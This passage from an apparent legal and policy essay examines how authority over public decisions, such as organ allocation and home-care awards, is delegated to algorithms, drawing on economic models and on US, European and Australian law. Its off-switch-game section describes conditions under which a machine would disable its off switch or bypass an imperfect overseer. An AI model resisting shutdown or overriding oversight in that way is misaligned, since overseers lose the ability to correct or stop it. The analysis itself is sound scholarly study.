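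In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) model a principal who can give the final decision to an AI system or to a person. The system's choices may be closer to what the principal wants, but a person without the power to decide a case has less reason to study it. A principal who wants the person to make that effort is more likely to give that person authority, to spend less on the system's reliability, and to adopt a system that may be biased.

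A simple example shows the logic of the last two results, which sound perverse. Suppose reviewers are right 95 percent of the time when they study a case. If the system is right 90 percent of the time, they may not think the extra 5 percentage points are worth an hour's work, and will accept its answer. If it is right only 75 percent of the time, they have a much stronger reason to study the case, and the agency could end up with better decisions than it would with the more accurate system.

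This is a theoretical result, and deliberately keeping a system unreliable would be hard to defend to the patients it misjudged. The case for giving people authority where their effort matters is stronger. A transplant surgeon can learn things about a donated lung that the match run does not include, and the power to refuse an offer gives the surgeon a reason to look for them.

### Shared errors

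The standard model covers one decision at a time, so it leaves out what happens when a single system repeats the same mistake in every case.

Suppose there are 10,000 cases, and the error in each has a standard deviation of τ. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out. Their variances add up to 10,000τ², so the total error has a standard deviation of 100τ. If all the cases share one error, nothing cancels, and the standard deviation of the total is 10,000τ.

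For a system that awards hours of home care with a typical error of one hour a week, that is the difference between a total error of about 100 hours across the programme and one of about 10,000. The expected squared error for each person is the same in both cases, so an agency that looked only at accuracy per case would see no difference, even though the larger total error could exhaust its budget.

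A correlation of only 0.01 between the errors in any two cases raises the standard deviation of the total to about 1,005τ, ten times the figure for independent errors. Human decisions are not fully independent either, since doctors read the same textbooks and officials attend the same training. The difference between people and machines is therefore smaller than the extreme figures suggest, though probably still large.

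An error that is the same for every patient, such as overstating survival by 100 days, does not change their ranking. Errors do harm when they affect one group but not the patients competing with it, as with the British cancer patients.

Shared errors are also easier to find and fix, which makes wide authority for a single system safer when someone checks its results early. Without such checks, it is much more dangerous. An auditor who rechecked 100 home-care awards that were all one hour too low would find an average error of one hour. If the errors were independent and of the same size, some too high and some too low, the average would typically be only about a tenth of an hour, which the auditor might miss. Correcting a shared formula once would also correct all 10,000 awards, whereas retraining 500 officials would take much longer.

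### The off-switch game

An agency can also let the system propose an action and have a person approve it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a machine that aims to serve a person should accept this kind of supervision. The machine, called a robot in the paper, moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it. The robot is unsure how much the action is worth to the person.

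Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting without consulting an overseer has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. A perfect overseer would allow the action only when it is good, so waiting for the overseer's decision has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

Now suppose the overseer makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, or 6 − 14*e*. If the overseer errs 20 percent of the time, waiting is worth 3.2. Waiting is worth nothing when *e* is 3/7, or about 43 percent, and above that the robot does better to switch itself off.

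The more confident the robot is that the action is good, the better the overseer has to be:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting blindly | Value with a perfect overseer | Highest error rate at which waiting is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | about 10% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that a robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational overseer, and that it gains whenever the action could turn out either good or bad. If the robot is certain what the action is worth, it has reason to wait only if the overseer never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that a robot with no uncertainty disables its off switch when the overseer's rationality is limited. In that version, the overseer first communicates a preference and the robot estimates the rest.

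Assuming a constant error rate may be too pessimistic. In the 2016 paper, the imperfect overseer errs mostly when little is at stake. With one plausible setting of that model, the overseer blocks the good action 27 percent of the time but allows the bad one only 12 percent of the time, and waiting is worth about 3.4. We would need data on real reviewers to know whether they do this well.

A robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants also achieves less because it asks the overseer too often, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The game also leaves out the overseer's time. In the last row of the table, even a perfect overseer adds only 1 to the value of acting without review, so review isn't worthwhile if the time it takes is worth more than that.

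The game is also limited, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, because the robot can learn what the action is worth only from the overseer. If it could learn this elsewhere, it might do better to disable the switch, investigate and then decide for itself.

Today's organ allocators do not resist being switched off, but the game is still useful for deciding which cases they should refer to a person. A points table always produces a highest score, and that score does not show whether the weights might be wrong. The table therefore refers cases only if its designers specify when it should, such as when a different set of admissible weights would change the ranking.

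### Aims left out of the objective

A reviewer can catch a bad proposal but not a gradual decline in something nobody measures. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a system keeps optimising an objective that omits some of the principal's aims.

Suppose a clinic divides 100 nurse-hours a week between testing for an infection and follow-up care for those who have it. The total benefit is the square root of the hours spent on testing plus the square root of the hours spent on follow-up, so each extra hour on either helps less than the one before. The system's objective counts only infections found, so it keeps improving as the system moves hours into testing. The total benefit starts at 13.4 with 20 hours of testing, rises to 14.1 at 50 hours, then falls to 13.4 at 80 and 10 at 100.

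Someone who evaluated the system after its first few weeks would have found that it worked. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell report the same pattern in their example of a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Overall value eventually drops below its starting point, whichever two of the four the objective includes.

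The main theorem identifies when an incomplete objective makes the principal worse off without limit. Pushing any aim far enough must eventually become either impossible or harmful overall, and at least one omitted aim must be able to fall very low. The clinic's loss stops at 10 because follow-up care cannot fall below zero hours. Many omissions in organ allocation have similar limits. If a liver score ignores quality of life, the wrong patients may be ranked first, but each liver still goes to someone who needs one. The theorem is more worrying for systems that control budgets or staff, where neglect can keep getting worse.

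Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that under certain conditions, a very capable system that pursues virtually any fixed objective defined by outcomes will cause a catastrophe. Specifying a safe objective would require an impractical amount of information about what people want. Simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, because causing a catastrophe takes competence. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. Software that only ranks patients on a list is already limited in this way, much more than an agent that could also rewrite records, place orders and move staff.

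One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to stop the system from changing anything its objective omits. In the clinic, this would mean keeping the hours of follow-up care constant and letting the system use only the remaining hours to improve testing. This prevents the harm, but it requires people to know what they left out of the objective.

The other remedy is to revise the objective regularly, so that it always contains the aims for which each unit of resources currently matters most. At the clinic, that aim is testing until testing reaches 50 hours, and then someone should change the objective. This works only if the system does not waste resources and acts slowly compared with the people who revise its objective.

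*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares such revisions to the renegotiation of business contracts, which people often leave incomplete because they expect to revise them once they know more. Public bodies can be slow to renegotiate, as the delays in updating the British liver score showed. Such delays do harm even with a fixed formula, which keeps making the same mistake. A system that shifted the clinic's hours every week could make its mistake worse, cutting follow-up care to nothing long before the revision arrived.

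## American law on delegating public authority

In the economists' model, a principal can set any limits it likes and revise them at will. American law, by contrast, restricts what Congress may delegate to an agency and what an agency may delegate to others, and the President's veto can make a grant of power much harder to withdraw than to make. Judges developed these rules for officials and companies, so applying them to software requires some argument.

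### What the transplant act delegates

Most federal statutes give a power to a department, which may then hire others to help. The National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 instead required HHS to arrange for a network and gave duties directly to that network. The network must match organs to patients, set the medical criteria for matching, invite public comment on those criteria, and help distribute organs "equitably" across the country.

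Since the 2023 amendment, HHS no longer has to give all of this work to one private nonprofit and can divide it among several contractors. Congress also removed a cap on federal funding for the network. But it did not change the wording on criteria and fairness, so HHS gained control over the institution without any new guidance on how much weight to give urgency or distance.

The Act clearly allows computers to do the matching, since it mentions them, but whether a computer may choose the criteria is less clear. The match has to follow "established medical criteria", and a court could reasonably read "established" to mean that someone settles the criteria before the match. The lung score fits that reading, but a system that revised its own weights after every transplant probably would not.

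### The intelligible principle

The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. The nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from giving that power away, although Congress may leave officials discretion in carrying out a law. In *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), an importer challenged a law that let the President adjust tariffs to offset differences in production costs at home and abroad. The Supreme Court upheld the law because Congress had given him an "intelligible principle" to follow.

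Courts almost always find such a principle. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking one only twice, both in 1935. One of those cases concerned a power to issue "codes of fair competition" for whole industries, including New York's poultry trade. Congress had at least barred codes that promoted monopoly or oppressed small firms. Keane, in *The Nondelegation Doctrine After Loper Bright*, argues that this wording would pass the modern test, and that the test is therefore too weak.

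*Gundy v. United States* (2019) shows how a court can find a principle in sparse wording. Congress had let the Attorney General "specify the applicability" of sex-offender registration to people convicted before the law passed. Justice Elena Kagan's plurality opinion drew on the law's purpose and history to read this as an order to register those people as soon as feasible, and the Court upheld the law. Justice Neil Gorsuch objected in dissent that the provision did not mention feasibility. According to a Harvard Law Review comment, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), four justices signalled support for a stricter doctrine, and commentators predicted a revival.

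In June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld another broad delegation by six votes to three in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, rather than reviving the nondelegation doctrine. The case concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service for rural areas, people on low incomes, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate carriers pay by dividing the fund's projected expenses by the carriers' projected revenue. For the first quarter of 2022, the rate was 25.2 percent of that revenue. Congress had set no maximum and required only that contributions be "sufficient".

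The challengers wanted a numerical limit on what the FCC could raise. Kagan, now writing for the majority, replied that a limit of $5 trillion would meet that demand without restraining the agency. The word "sufficient" did restrain the FCC, because Congress had specified whom the fund should serve and which services qualified. Congress must make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority, with standards that let courts and the public check whether the agency has obeyed. It must give more guidance when the power affects the whole economy than when it covers a narrow technical matter. A post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, suggests that lower courts may develop this idea further.

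The transplant Act would very likely survive a nondelegation challenge because it covers a narrow field and calls for matching organs to patients by medical criteria and distributing them equitably. Congress does not have to decide whether urgency deserves 23.61 points or 40. A law requiring HHS to have an AI system distribute all scarce medical resources "in the public interest" would be more vulnerable. The Court has accepted "public interest" as a standard before, but it read the phrase alongside other limits in each statute, and this power would be far larger than the ones it upheld.

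The test does not fully address the problem of opaque software. A statute's standards can be clear enough for a court to apply, yet the court may be unable to tell whether a model followed them. That would defeat one of the reasons for requiring clear standards, but it would not make the statute unconstitutional, so a challenger would have to attack the agency's decision instead.

### The major questions doctrine

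A court can also uphold a statute but read it narrowly. Under the major questions doctrine, officials who claim a power of great economic or political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. The Supreme Court has rejected officials' claims that they had the power to cancel $430 billion in student debt and to impose a vaccine mandate on 84 million people, although the wording of the statutes could be read to allow both.

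In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 2026), the Supreme Court ruled six to three against President Trump's emergency tariffs, holding that a power to "regulate" imports in an emergency did not include a power to tax them. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, so the doctrine did not have the support of a majority of the Court. The other three, Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson, thought ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough.

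Justice Gorsuch compared officials to private agents. In an English case from 1827, a man had authorised an agent to act "generally for him", but the court held that the agent could not accept certain debts on his behalf. In another, from 1841, a mine manager could not borrow on the owner's credit, even in an emergency. On this view, a general grant of authority covers usual business, and anything extraordinary needs express permission.

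The organ network routinely ranks transplant patients by computer, and the National Organ Transplant Act expressly provides for this. The major questions doctrine would matter more if HHS claimed that its general authority over Medicare allowed it to let an AI system decide coverage for every patient. The cost, the number of people affected and the lack of precedent would all count against that claim.

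HHS would have a good argument, though, that it does not acquire a new power by using software to decide claims it already decides. The doctrine limits the powers an agency can assert, so challengers would have to show that automation had changed the power itself, for example by allowing HHS to review treatments it had never reviewed before.

### Who decides what a statute means

Until 2024, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice, and judges now decide for themselves which reading is best. But sometimes the best reading is that Congress left a choice to the agency, for example by telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "reasonable". The court then sets the limits of the agency's discretion and checks that the agency gave sound reasons for its choice.

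Under this distinction, the lung score's weight on urgency looks like a choice that the Act leaves open. The points for past living donors are harder to defend because they reward a past act. A judge would have to decide whether those points count as "medical criteria" or whether the duty to distribute organs "equitably" covers them. HHS could argue for either reading, but the judge would no longer have to accept a reading just because it was reasonable.

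If an agency used a language model to decide who was at "highest risk", a court would settle the legal meaning of the phrase itself and give the model's interpretation no special standing. Getting such a question to court may be harder. Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, recall Citron's earlier finding that programmers who turn a law into code often change it, and that courts rarely get to review the changes. Colorado's benefits system applied more than 900 rules that the state had never put out for public comment. It ended Medicaid cover for breast cancer patients because of income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised.

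### Passing authority to outsiders

Agencies often want to hand part of their authority to someone else, which is called subdelegation. The leading case is *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004). The FCC had let state commissions decide which parts of local telephone networks the established companies had to share with competitors. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the FCC had to decide this itself. Courts presume that an agency may delegate authority to its own staff but may not delegate it to outsiders, including state governments, unless Congress has clearly allowed it. Outsiders may not share the agency's aims, and delegating to them may leave voters unsure whom to blame.

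The court still allowed outsiders to collect facts and give advice. An agency could therefore hire a company to gather patients' records, fit a model and recommend weights. But the arrangement would probably be unlawful if the company's weights took effect without any official adopting them. The organ network's role is easier to justify legally, because Congress itself told the network to establish the criteria.

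Congress faces limits when it gives power to a private body. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and their workers agree on wages and hours that would bind smaller competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, it upheld a law under which boards of coal producers proposed prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. Private bodies may therefore help to govern if they work under a government agency's supervision.

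*Consumers' Research* applied this private nondelegation doctrine to the nonprofit company that administers the telecoms fund. The company adds up carriers' revenue and estimates the fund's costs, but the FCC appoints its board, approves its budget and can revise its figures. When a rule is unclear, the company must ask the FCC. The challengers argued that the FCC rubber-stamped the company's work. The Supreme Court answered that it did not matter how often the FCC disagreed, as long as nothing could take effect without the FCC's approval.

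Courts disagree about how much supervision is enough when a private body also enforces rules. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) describes a split over the private authority that polices doping and safety in horseracing under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found the arrangement unconstitutional because the authority could investigate, fine and sue without asking the FTC first. The Sixth Circuit upheld it, partly because the FTC could write rules to tighten its control. Requests for the Supreme Court to settle the matter were pending in September 2026.

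The organ network has more independence than the telecoms company:

| | Telecoms fund company | Horseracing authority | Organ network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rules | The FCC | The authority proposes them and the FTC approves them | The network's board |
| What can take effect without government approval | Nothing | Investigations, lawsuits and penalties | Allocation policies, though not as federal law |
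| What the government can do | Revise any figure | Reverse penalties and write new rules | Approve a policy or direct the network to revise it |

The worry in *Carter Coal* also applies fairly well to the network. Many of its board members work for hospitals that compete for the same organs, and changing the weight on distance can move organs from one hospital to another. If the network's policies had the force of federal law without anyone in government approving them, the arrangement's legality would be in serious doubt.

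A court might avoid the issue by treating the network as part of the government. According to the Congressional Research Service, judges ask whether Congress created the body by statute, whether it serves government purposes, and whether the government has permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. Some also look at who controls its budget and daily work. The network serves a government purpose, but its members elect its board, so it is probably private.

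### Whether the network's policies bind anyone

A separate federal statute requires transplant hospitals to follow the network's "rules and requirements" to take part in Medicare and Medicaid. HHS has held since 1989 that only policies the Secretary has formally approved count as such rules, so a hospital that departs from the lung score breaks its membership agreement but not federal law. Without this interpretation, every network policy would be close to compulsory.

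The network can say that it only recommends, which makes its position safer under the private nondelegation doctrine. But this defense is incomplete, because a hospital cannot do transplants outside the network and so has little choice about signing the membership agreement. The ranking also determines which patients are offered an organ, though patients never agreed to anything.

The same legal status can also reduce the public's protection, as *Callahan v. HHS* (2019) shows. In December 2018, the network's board voted to offer livers first within circles around the donor's hospital instead of within fixed local areas. Patients and hospitals sued, arguing that the Secretary should have sent the plan to an advisory committee and published it in the Federal Register for comment, as the transplant rule requires for significant policies.

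The Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Georgia and two neighbouring states, thought this argument unlikely to succeed. It read the rule as requiring those steps only for policies that the network wants to make legally enforceable, and the network had not asked to make this one enforceable. The court sent the challengers' other claims back to the trial judge, who also declined to block the policy. It took effect in February 2020. The appeals court did not decide whether the circles were fair or whether the network had too much power.

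A policy that decided which patients got livers across the country avoided the government's fullest review because it was not formally binding. The network had held its own public consultation, but no elected official, nor anyone who answers directly to one, had to take responsibility for the final weights. Requiring the Secretary to approve an allocation formula would strengthen the network's constitutional position and bring more public scrutiny, but it would also slow corrections.

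### Whether a machine can be the agency's tool

None of these cases treats software as the body that receives authority. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that agencies can use machine learning within existing law, because a machine can serve as a tool of the officials who use it. Their case has roughly these steps:

1. Congress gives an agency authority and a goal.
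2. To use a learning system, the agency must write the goal as an objective function, a formula for the system to maximise. The system therefore always has an intelligible principle.
3. Courts distrust private delegates because they have interests of their own, and a machine has none.
4. Officials choose the system and its objective, and they can change it or switch it off, so they keep the final authority.
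5. Something that serves officials in this way is a tool, much like a measuring instrument, and using a tool does not give authority away.

The second step is the weakest. Calo and Citron doubt that an objective function resembles an intelligible principle at all, and the case law gives two reasons to agree. First, the principle has to come from Congress. The Supreme Court held in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) that an agency cannot fix a statute that lacks one by adopting its own limits. Second, a formula can be precise without giving the right guidance, as the $5 trillion example shows. "Maximise infections found" is exact, but it omits fair coverage even if the statute requires it.

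Coglianese and Lehr's argument does not need the objective function to supply an adequate principle if the statute already contains one. Writing the objective down still helps, because a court can compare it with the statute.

The third step is correct that software has no interests of its own, but it gives too little attention to the interests of the people who supply it. A vendor may want to keep its method secret, sell the same model to several states or satisfy an agency that hopes to cut spending. Software can also be biased without having interests, as with the British liver score's bias against cancer patients. The law on private delegates addresses vendors' interests better than it addresses bias in the software.

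The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Under *Consumers' Research*, a private body's proposals are lawful if an agency has to approve them, "regardless of how freely given" the approval is. A court that applied the same standard to software would accept an official approving 10,000 awards of home care without reading them. The agency would keep its legal authority but exercise hardly any judgement. This supports Coglianese and Lehr's legal conclusion, but it also shows that their conclusion does little to guarantee that officials will exercise judgement.

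Whether the last step holds depends on the system. A thermometer reports a quantity that has one correct value. A fixed formula is close enough, because people have already chosen its weights. A learning system that divides tests between two towns may also set how much fairness counts against the number of infections found, and no instrument can measure the right balance. A judge might still call the system a tool if an official adopted its results, but the official would then be responsible for a choice that nobody had considered.

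### Automation and the reasons for delegating

Courts let Congress delegate power to agencies because agencies have expertise that Congress lacks and can respond more flexibly. Calo and Citron's main objection is that an agency gives up the qualities that justified its power if it buys software that it does not understand and cannot adjust. They think Coglianese and Lehr confuse the legal test for delegation with the reasons behind it. They add that if software is going to make the decisions, Congress could hire the software company itself.

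Their best example comes from Arkansas. Until 2016, nurses there used a 286-question survey to interview disabled people on Medicaid, then decided how many hours of home care each person needed, up to 56 a week. The state replaced the nurses' judgement with an algorithm that sorted people into tiers. It cut an amputee's care because the person had no "foot problems". Officials showed their lack of expertise when they admitted in court that they did not know how the system worked and had not noticed errors that the patients' lawyers found. The agency also lacked flexibility, because people stayed in their tier when their needs changed.

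Calo and Citron acknowledge that lawsuits expose the worst systems, though they suspect that many others have escaped notice. Most of their examples come from states, but the federal doctrines apply to Congress and federal agencies. They accept that officials could learn how their systems work and build them to allow for discretion and updates, but after two decades of failures they doubt that officials will. However, a survey they cite found that federal agencies had built 53 percent of their AI applications themselves, which suggests that at least some of the expertise remains in government.

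The objection is also too broad if it counts any loss of individual discretion against an agency. The Social Security Administration has long used a table to decide many disability claims based on a person's age, education, work experience and physical capacity. The Supreme Court upheld the table in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), although the statute called for individual decisions. The agency could settle general questions once, by rule, instead of reopening them in every case. Experts had used their judgement when they wrote the table.

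The lung score is like that table. Doctors and statisticians chose its parts and can explain what each one does, and the board can change a weight when the results look wrong. Their expertise still shapes decisions, but they apply it at an earlier stage. Calo and Citron's objection is convincing against systems like the one in Arkansas, and it would apply to the organ network if its committees came to rely on a model they could not explain or correct. Calo and Citron would let agencies adopt automation, but only where it adds to the expertise and flexibility that justify the agencies' power.

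Their argument is more useful to legislators than to litigants. A judge applying the current tests asks whether Congress gave enough guidance and whether officials kept the final say, and can answer both questions without finding out whether anyone at the agency understands the software. Lawyers for patients in such cases have had more success with due process claims, which rest on the right to notice and a fair chance to object.

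### Why delegated power is hard to take back

Congress can repeal a delegation, but a President who has gained power from a law can veto its repeal. If every member votes, and leaving aside the Senate's procedural hurdles, 218 representatives and 51 senators can pass a bill that grants a power. Overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators. A President with the support of 34 senators can therefore keep a power that large majorities in both houses want back.

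Diedrich (2026), in *Delegation Running Ratchet*, calls this the retrieval problem, a phrase Gorsuch used during the argument over the tariffs. Diedrich wants courts to consider it, along with clarity and breadth, when they judge a delegation. The problem is worst when the power belongs to the President or to an official the President can dismiss, such as the Secretary of HHS.

Diedrich finds that delegations to private bodies do not create this problem, because private bodies have no veto. On that measure, the original transplant Act was easier to undo than an ordinary grant of power to HHS. The 2023 amendment gave the department more control over the network, which made the delegated power somewhat harder for Congress to take back. A President had little reason to veto that amendment, but might well veto a bill that removed the department's added control.

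Congress has fewer ways around the veto than it once had. It used to write laws that let one or both houses cancel an official's decision by majority vote, until the Supreme Court ruled this unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). It could also give a power to an independent commission whose members the President could not fire at will, which left the President with less reason to defend that power. Diedrich expected the Court to weaken the members' protection from dismissal. The Court has since struck down the limits on dismissing FTC commissioners, according to *Justice Gorsuch charts the path*, an article by the Pacific Legal Foundation, which welcomed the ruling.

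Congress can still exert influence through its control over spending. When HHS tried to take a larger part in organ policy in 1998, Congress first delayed its rule through a spending bill, which a President cannot easily veto without shutting down parts of the government. A writer for Lawfare argues that Congress has various such tools even when a President threatens a veto. Diedrich points out that they work less well against a body with its own income. This limits their use against the organ network, because hospitals' registration fees pay for much of its work.

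A time limit is more reliable because the power ends unless Congress renews it. One trade law, for instance, lets the President impose an import surcharge for only 150 days. Organ matching cannot stop on a fixed date, but Congress could make the authority to change the formula expire after a set period and keep the last approved formula in use until Congress acts.

A legislature may find it hard to take a task back from a machine, even though software cannot veto a bill. Arkansas could have repealed its algorithm in a day, but if the nurses who used to assess patients had found other jobs by then, the state would have had to hire and train replacements before anyone could decide how much care each person needed.

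## Laws that limit automated discretionary decisions

American courts have to test software against doctrines that judges developed for officials and private companies. Germany and Finland have written rules specifically for software, which bar it from deciding alone when a case calls for discretion. English and Australian judges rely mostly on older law about how public bodies make decisions. The European Union regulates automated decisions about people whether or not they involve discretion.

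### Germany

German authorities have been able to fully automate decisions in individual cases since 1 January 2017, as Ludwigs and Velling recount. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows this only if a legal provision permits the automation and the authority has neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of judgment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*).

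*Ermessen* is the choice of what to do once the legal conditions are met, as when a law says an authority "may" close a dirty restaurant. It is close to Dworkin's strong discretion. *Beurteilungsspielraum* is an authority's leeway in assessing whether the conditions are met. Courts largely accept that assessment, as they do with examiners' marks. This leeway is closer to judgement, so the German rule excludes more than choices among permitted outcomes.

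The usual reason for the rule is that an official exercising discretion must consider the particular person's circumstances, and a program can account only for those its designers foresaw. An authority could not escape section 35a by proving that its software made better choices than its staff.

Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets broadcasters send fully automated notices for the fee that German households pay for public broadcasting, but only where the broadcasters have no discretion or margin of assessment. These notices are easy to automate because the fee is a flat rate per home, and a system mostly needs data on who lives where.

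A household that asks for an exemption because of "special hardship" is a harder case. German courts usually treat such a vague phrase as having one correct meaning, and they fully review whether the broadcaster applied it correctly. On that view the broadcaster has no margin of assessment, and the rule would apparently allow a computer to decide what counts as hardship. Nobody could have written a program to do this in 2017, but a language model could now attempt it.

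A looser provision covers social benefits, including statutory health insurance. Section 31a of Book X of the Social Code allows full automation when there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case, and it doesn't mention discretion.

### Finland

Finland's parliament approved a general law on automated decisions on 23 February 2023. It took effect on 1 May, with an 18-month grace period for systems already in use. According to *Automated decision-making*, published by Varma, a pension insurer subject to the law, a decision may be automated only if it needs no individual consideration. Hirvonen (2023) notes that the government's bill covered only rule-based automation. The transport agency, Traficom, therefore uses no learning AI for automated decisions and refers anything that needs case-by-case assessment to an official.

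The Finnish law also lets an official assess the parts of a case that need individual consideration and leave the rest to the computer. For example, a nurse could judge how much help a patient needs with washing and dressing, and software could convert that judgement into hours of care. This division of labour is sensible, but Arkansas used much the same one, and its patients suffered because the software converted the assessments badly.

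The law does not cover a decision that a computer drafts and an official signs. The Finnish Patent and Registration Office says that it does not count as automated decision-making when its system prepares a draft for an officer to handle. An agency could therefore automate a discretionary decision in practice by keeping an officer to approve the drafts.

Two University of Helsinki researchers read all the statements that organisations submitted while the government was preparing the law. They conclude in the university's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers* that the reform served the administration's needs more than citizens'. Sweden has gone further towards automation. Since July 2018, its Administration Act has listed automated procedure as one of the ways an authority may decide, with no exception for discretionary decisions.

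### France

French law focuses on whether officials control the rules the software applies. In 2018, parliament allowed public bodies to base more individual decisions on an algorithm alone. A group of senators objected that officials would give their rule-making power to systems that define their own rules.

France's constitutional court upheld the law in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (Conseil constitutionnel, 2018). It reasoned that the algorithm would only apply criteria that officials had defined beforehand, so they were not giving up any power. As safeguards, the law requires the agency to tell people that an algorithm made the decision and to explain the algorithm's main features on request. If they appeal, the agency cannot decide the appeal by algorithm alone. It also cannot base any decision solely on an algorithm that processes sensitive data, including health data.

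The court added that officials must understand the system and its changes well enough to explain in detail how it treated a particular person. An agency therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. This would rule out a system that adjusted its weights after every transplant, but not a survival model that statisticians refit each year, provided an official approved each new version.

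A French case on university admissions addressed how much an agency must reveal when software only assists people. Some universities used algorithms to help sort applications, and the law protected the details from disclosure. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) describes a students' union's challenge to this secrecy. The court upheld the law but required each university to publish its criteria and say how far it had used algorithms after admissions closed, which was too late for applicants to change that year's result.

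For allocating medical resources, the ban on health data probably matters more than the rule on self-revision. Under the ban, a French hospital authority could use a score based on patients' medical records to advise staff but not to replace them.

### Australia

Some Australian statutes treat a computer's output as an official decision. Under section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011, for example, a computer program's decision counts as the agency's own. Such a clause establishes who is responsible for the output, but it does not by itself limit automation to cases without discretion.

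Where no such clause applies, courts have to work out whether there was a decision at all. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.157 million, including A$335,000 in interest, and asked it to cancel the interest. In December 2014 an official entered details into a template, and a computer produced a letter that the official did not read before it went out. The letter said the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, including interest, if Pintarich paid by 30 January. He borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office then said it had never decided to cancel the interest, and eventually cancelled only a small part of it.

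The Federal Court of Australia ruled for the tax office, two judges to one, in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The majority agreed that the tax office's letter naturally read as a full settlement, but held that a decision also requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion", and that the official had not reached a conclusion about the interest. They thought the problem was unlikely to arise often.

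Justice Kerr, dissenting, expected the question of whether a computer-generated letter counts as a decision to arise more often as agencies automated. He thought people should be able to rely on what looked like a decision if the agency had produced it in its usual way. Otherwise an agency could disown any letter by saying that nobody had meant it. He also noted that the bank had lent Pintarich money on the strength of the letter.

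Taken literally, the majority's test would mean that people could not rely on automated decisions. An agency could withdraw an automated award of home care because no official had thought about it, and a patient refused care might have no "decision" to challenge in court. The case involved an official who meant to do something else, so a later court could limit the ruling to similar mistakes. *Deliberation and automation*, an article on the case, argues for a flexible, modern reading of the word "decision". That seems right, because a requirement for human thought does little for patients if it mainly frees the agency from commitments made through its own software.

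### England's rule against fettering discretion

English law forbids a public authority to "fetter" its discretion, which means following a policy so rigidly that it no longer considers individual cases. If Parliament has given an authority discretion, the authority must continue to use it.

The leading case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970). A government department could give grants for industrial equipment, but refused them for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal, holding that an authority with many applications may adopt a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, provided it will listen to anyone with something new to say.

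A policy that allows exceptions must give patients a real chance of qualifying for one. In *R v North West Lancashire Health Authority, ex parte A, D and G* (1999), a health authority refused to pay for gender reassignment surgery except in cases of overriding clinical need. The Court of Appeal ruled against the authority because the authority did not believe in the treatment, so in practice no patient could qualify.

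An automated score can be a lawful policy under these cases if a patient can ask a person to depart from it and that person is willing to do so. The British liver score looks vulnerable to legal challenge because patients cannot appeal their ranking. NHS Blood and Transplant could answer that transplant centres still allocate some livers themselves and can use these to help patients disadvantaged by the score. A court might not accept that as a substitute for considering the patient's own case.

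The rule against fettering discretion applies equally to a clerk following a flow chart, so it does not depend on any definition of AI. It also prevents an agency from removing its own discretion by writing a stricter policy. Parliament can remove that discretion by putting a formula in a statute, because the agency then has no discretion to fetter.

### When a score counts as a decision in EU law

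Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Such decisions can be based on health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, with safeguards in either case. Article 22 can cover refusals that follow mechanically from a statute as well as discretionary ones.

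In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, decided how far Article 22 reaches. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score but kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that lenders made the actual decisions.

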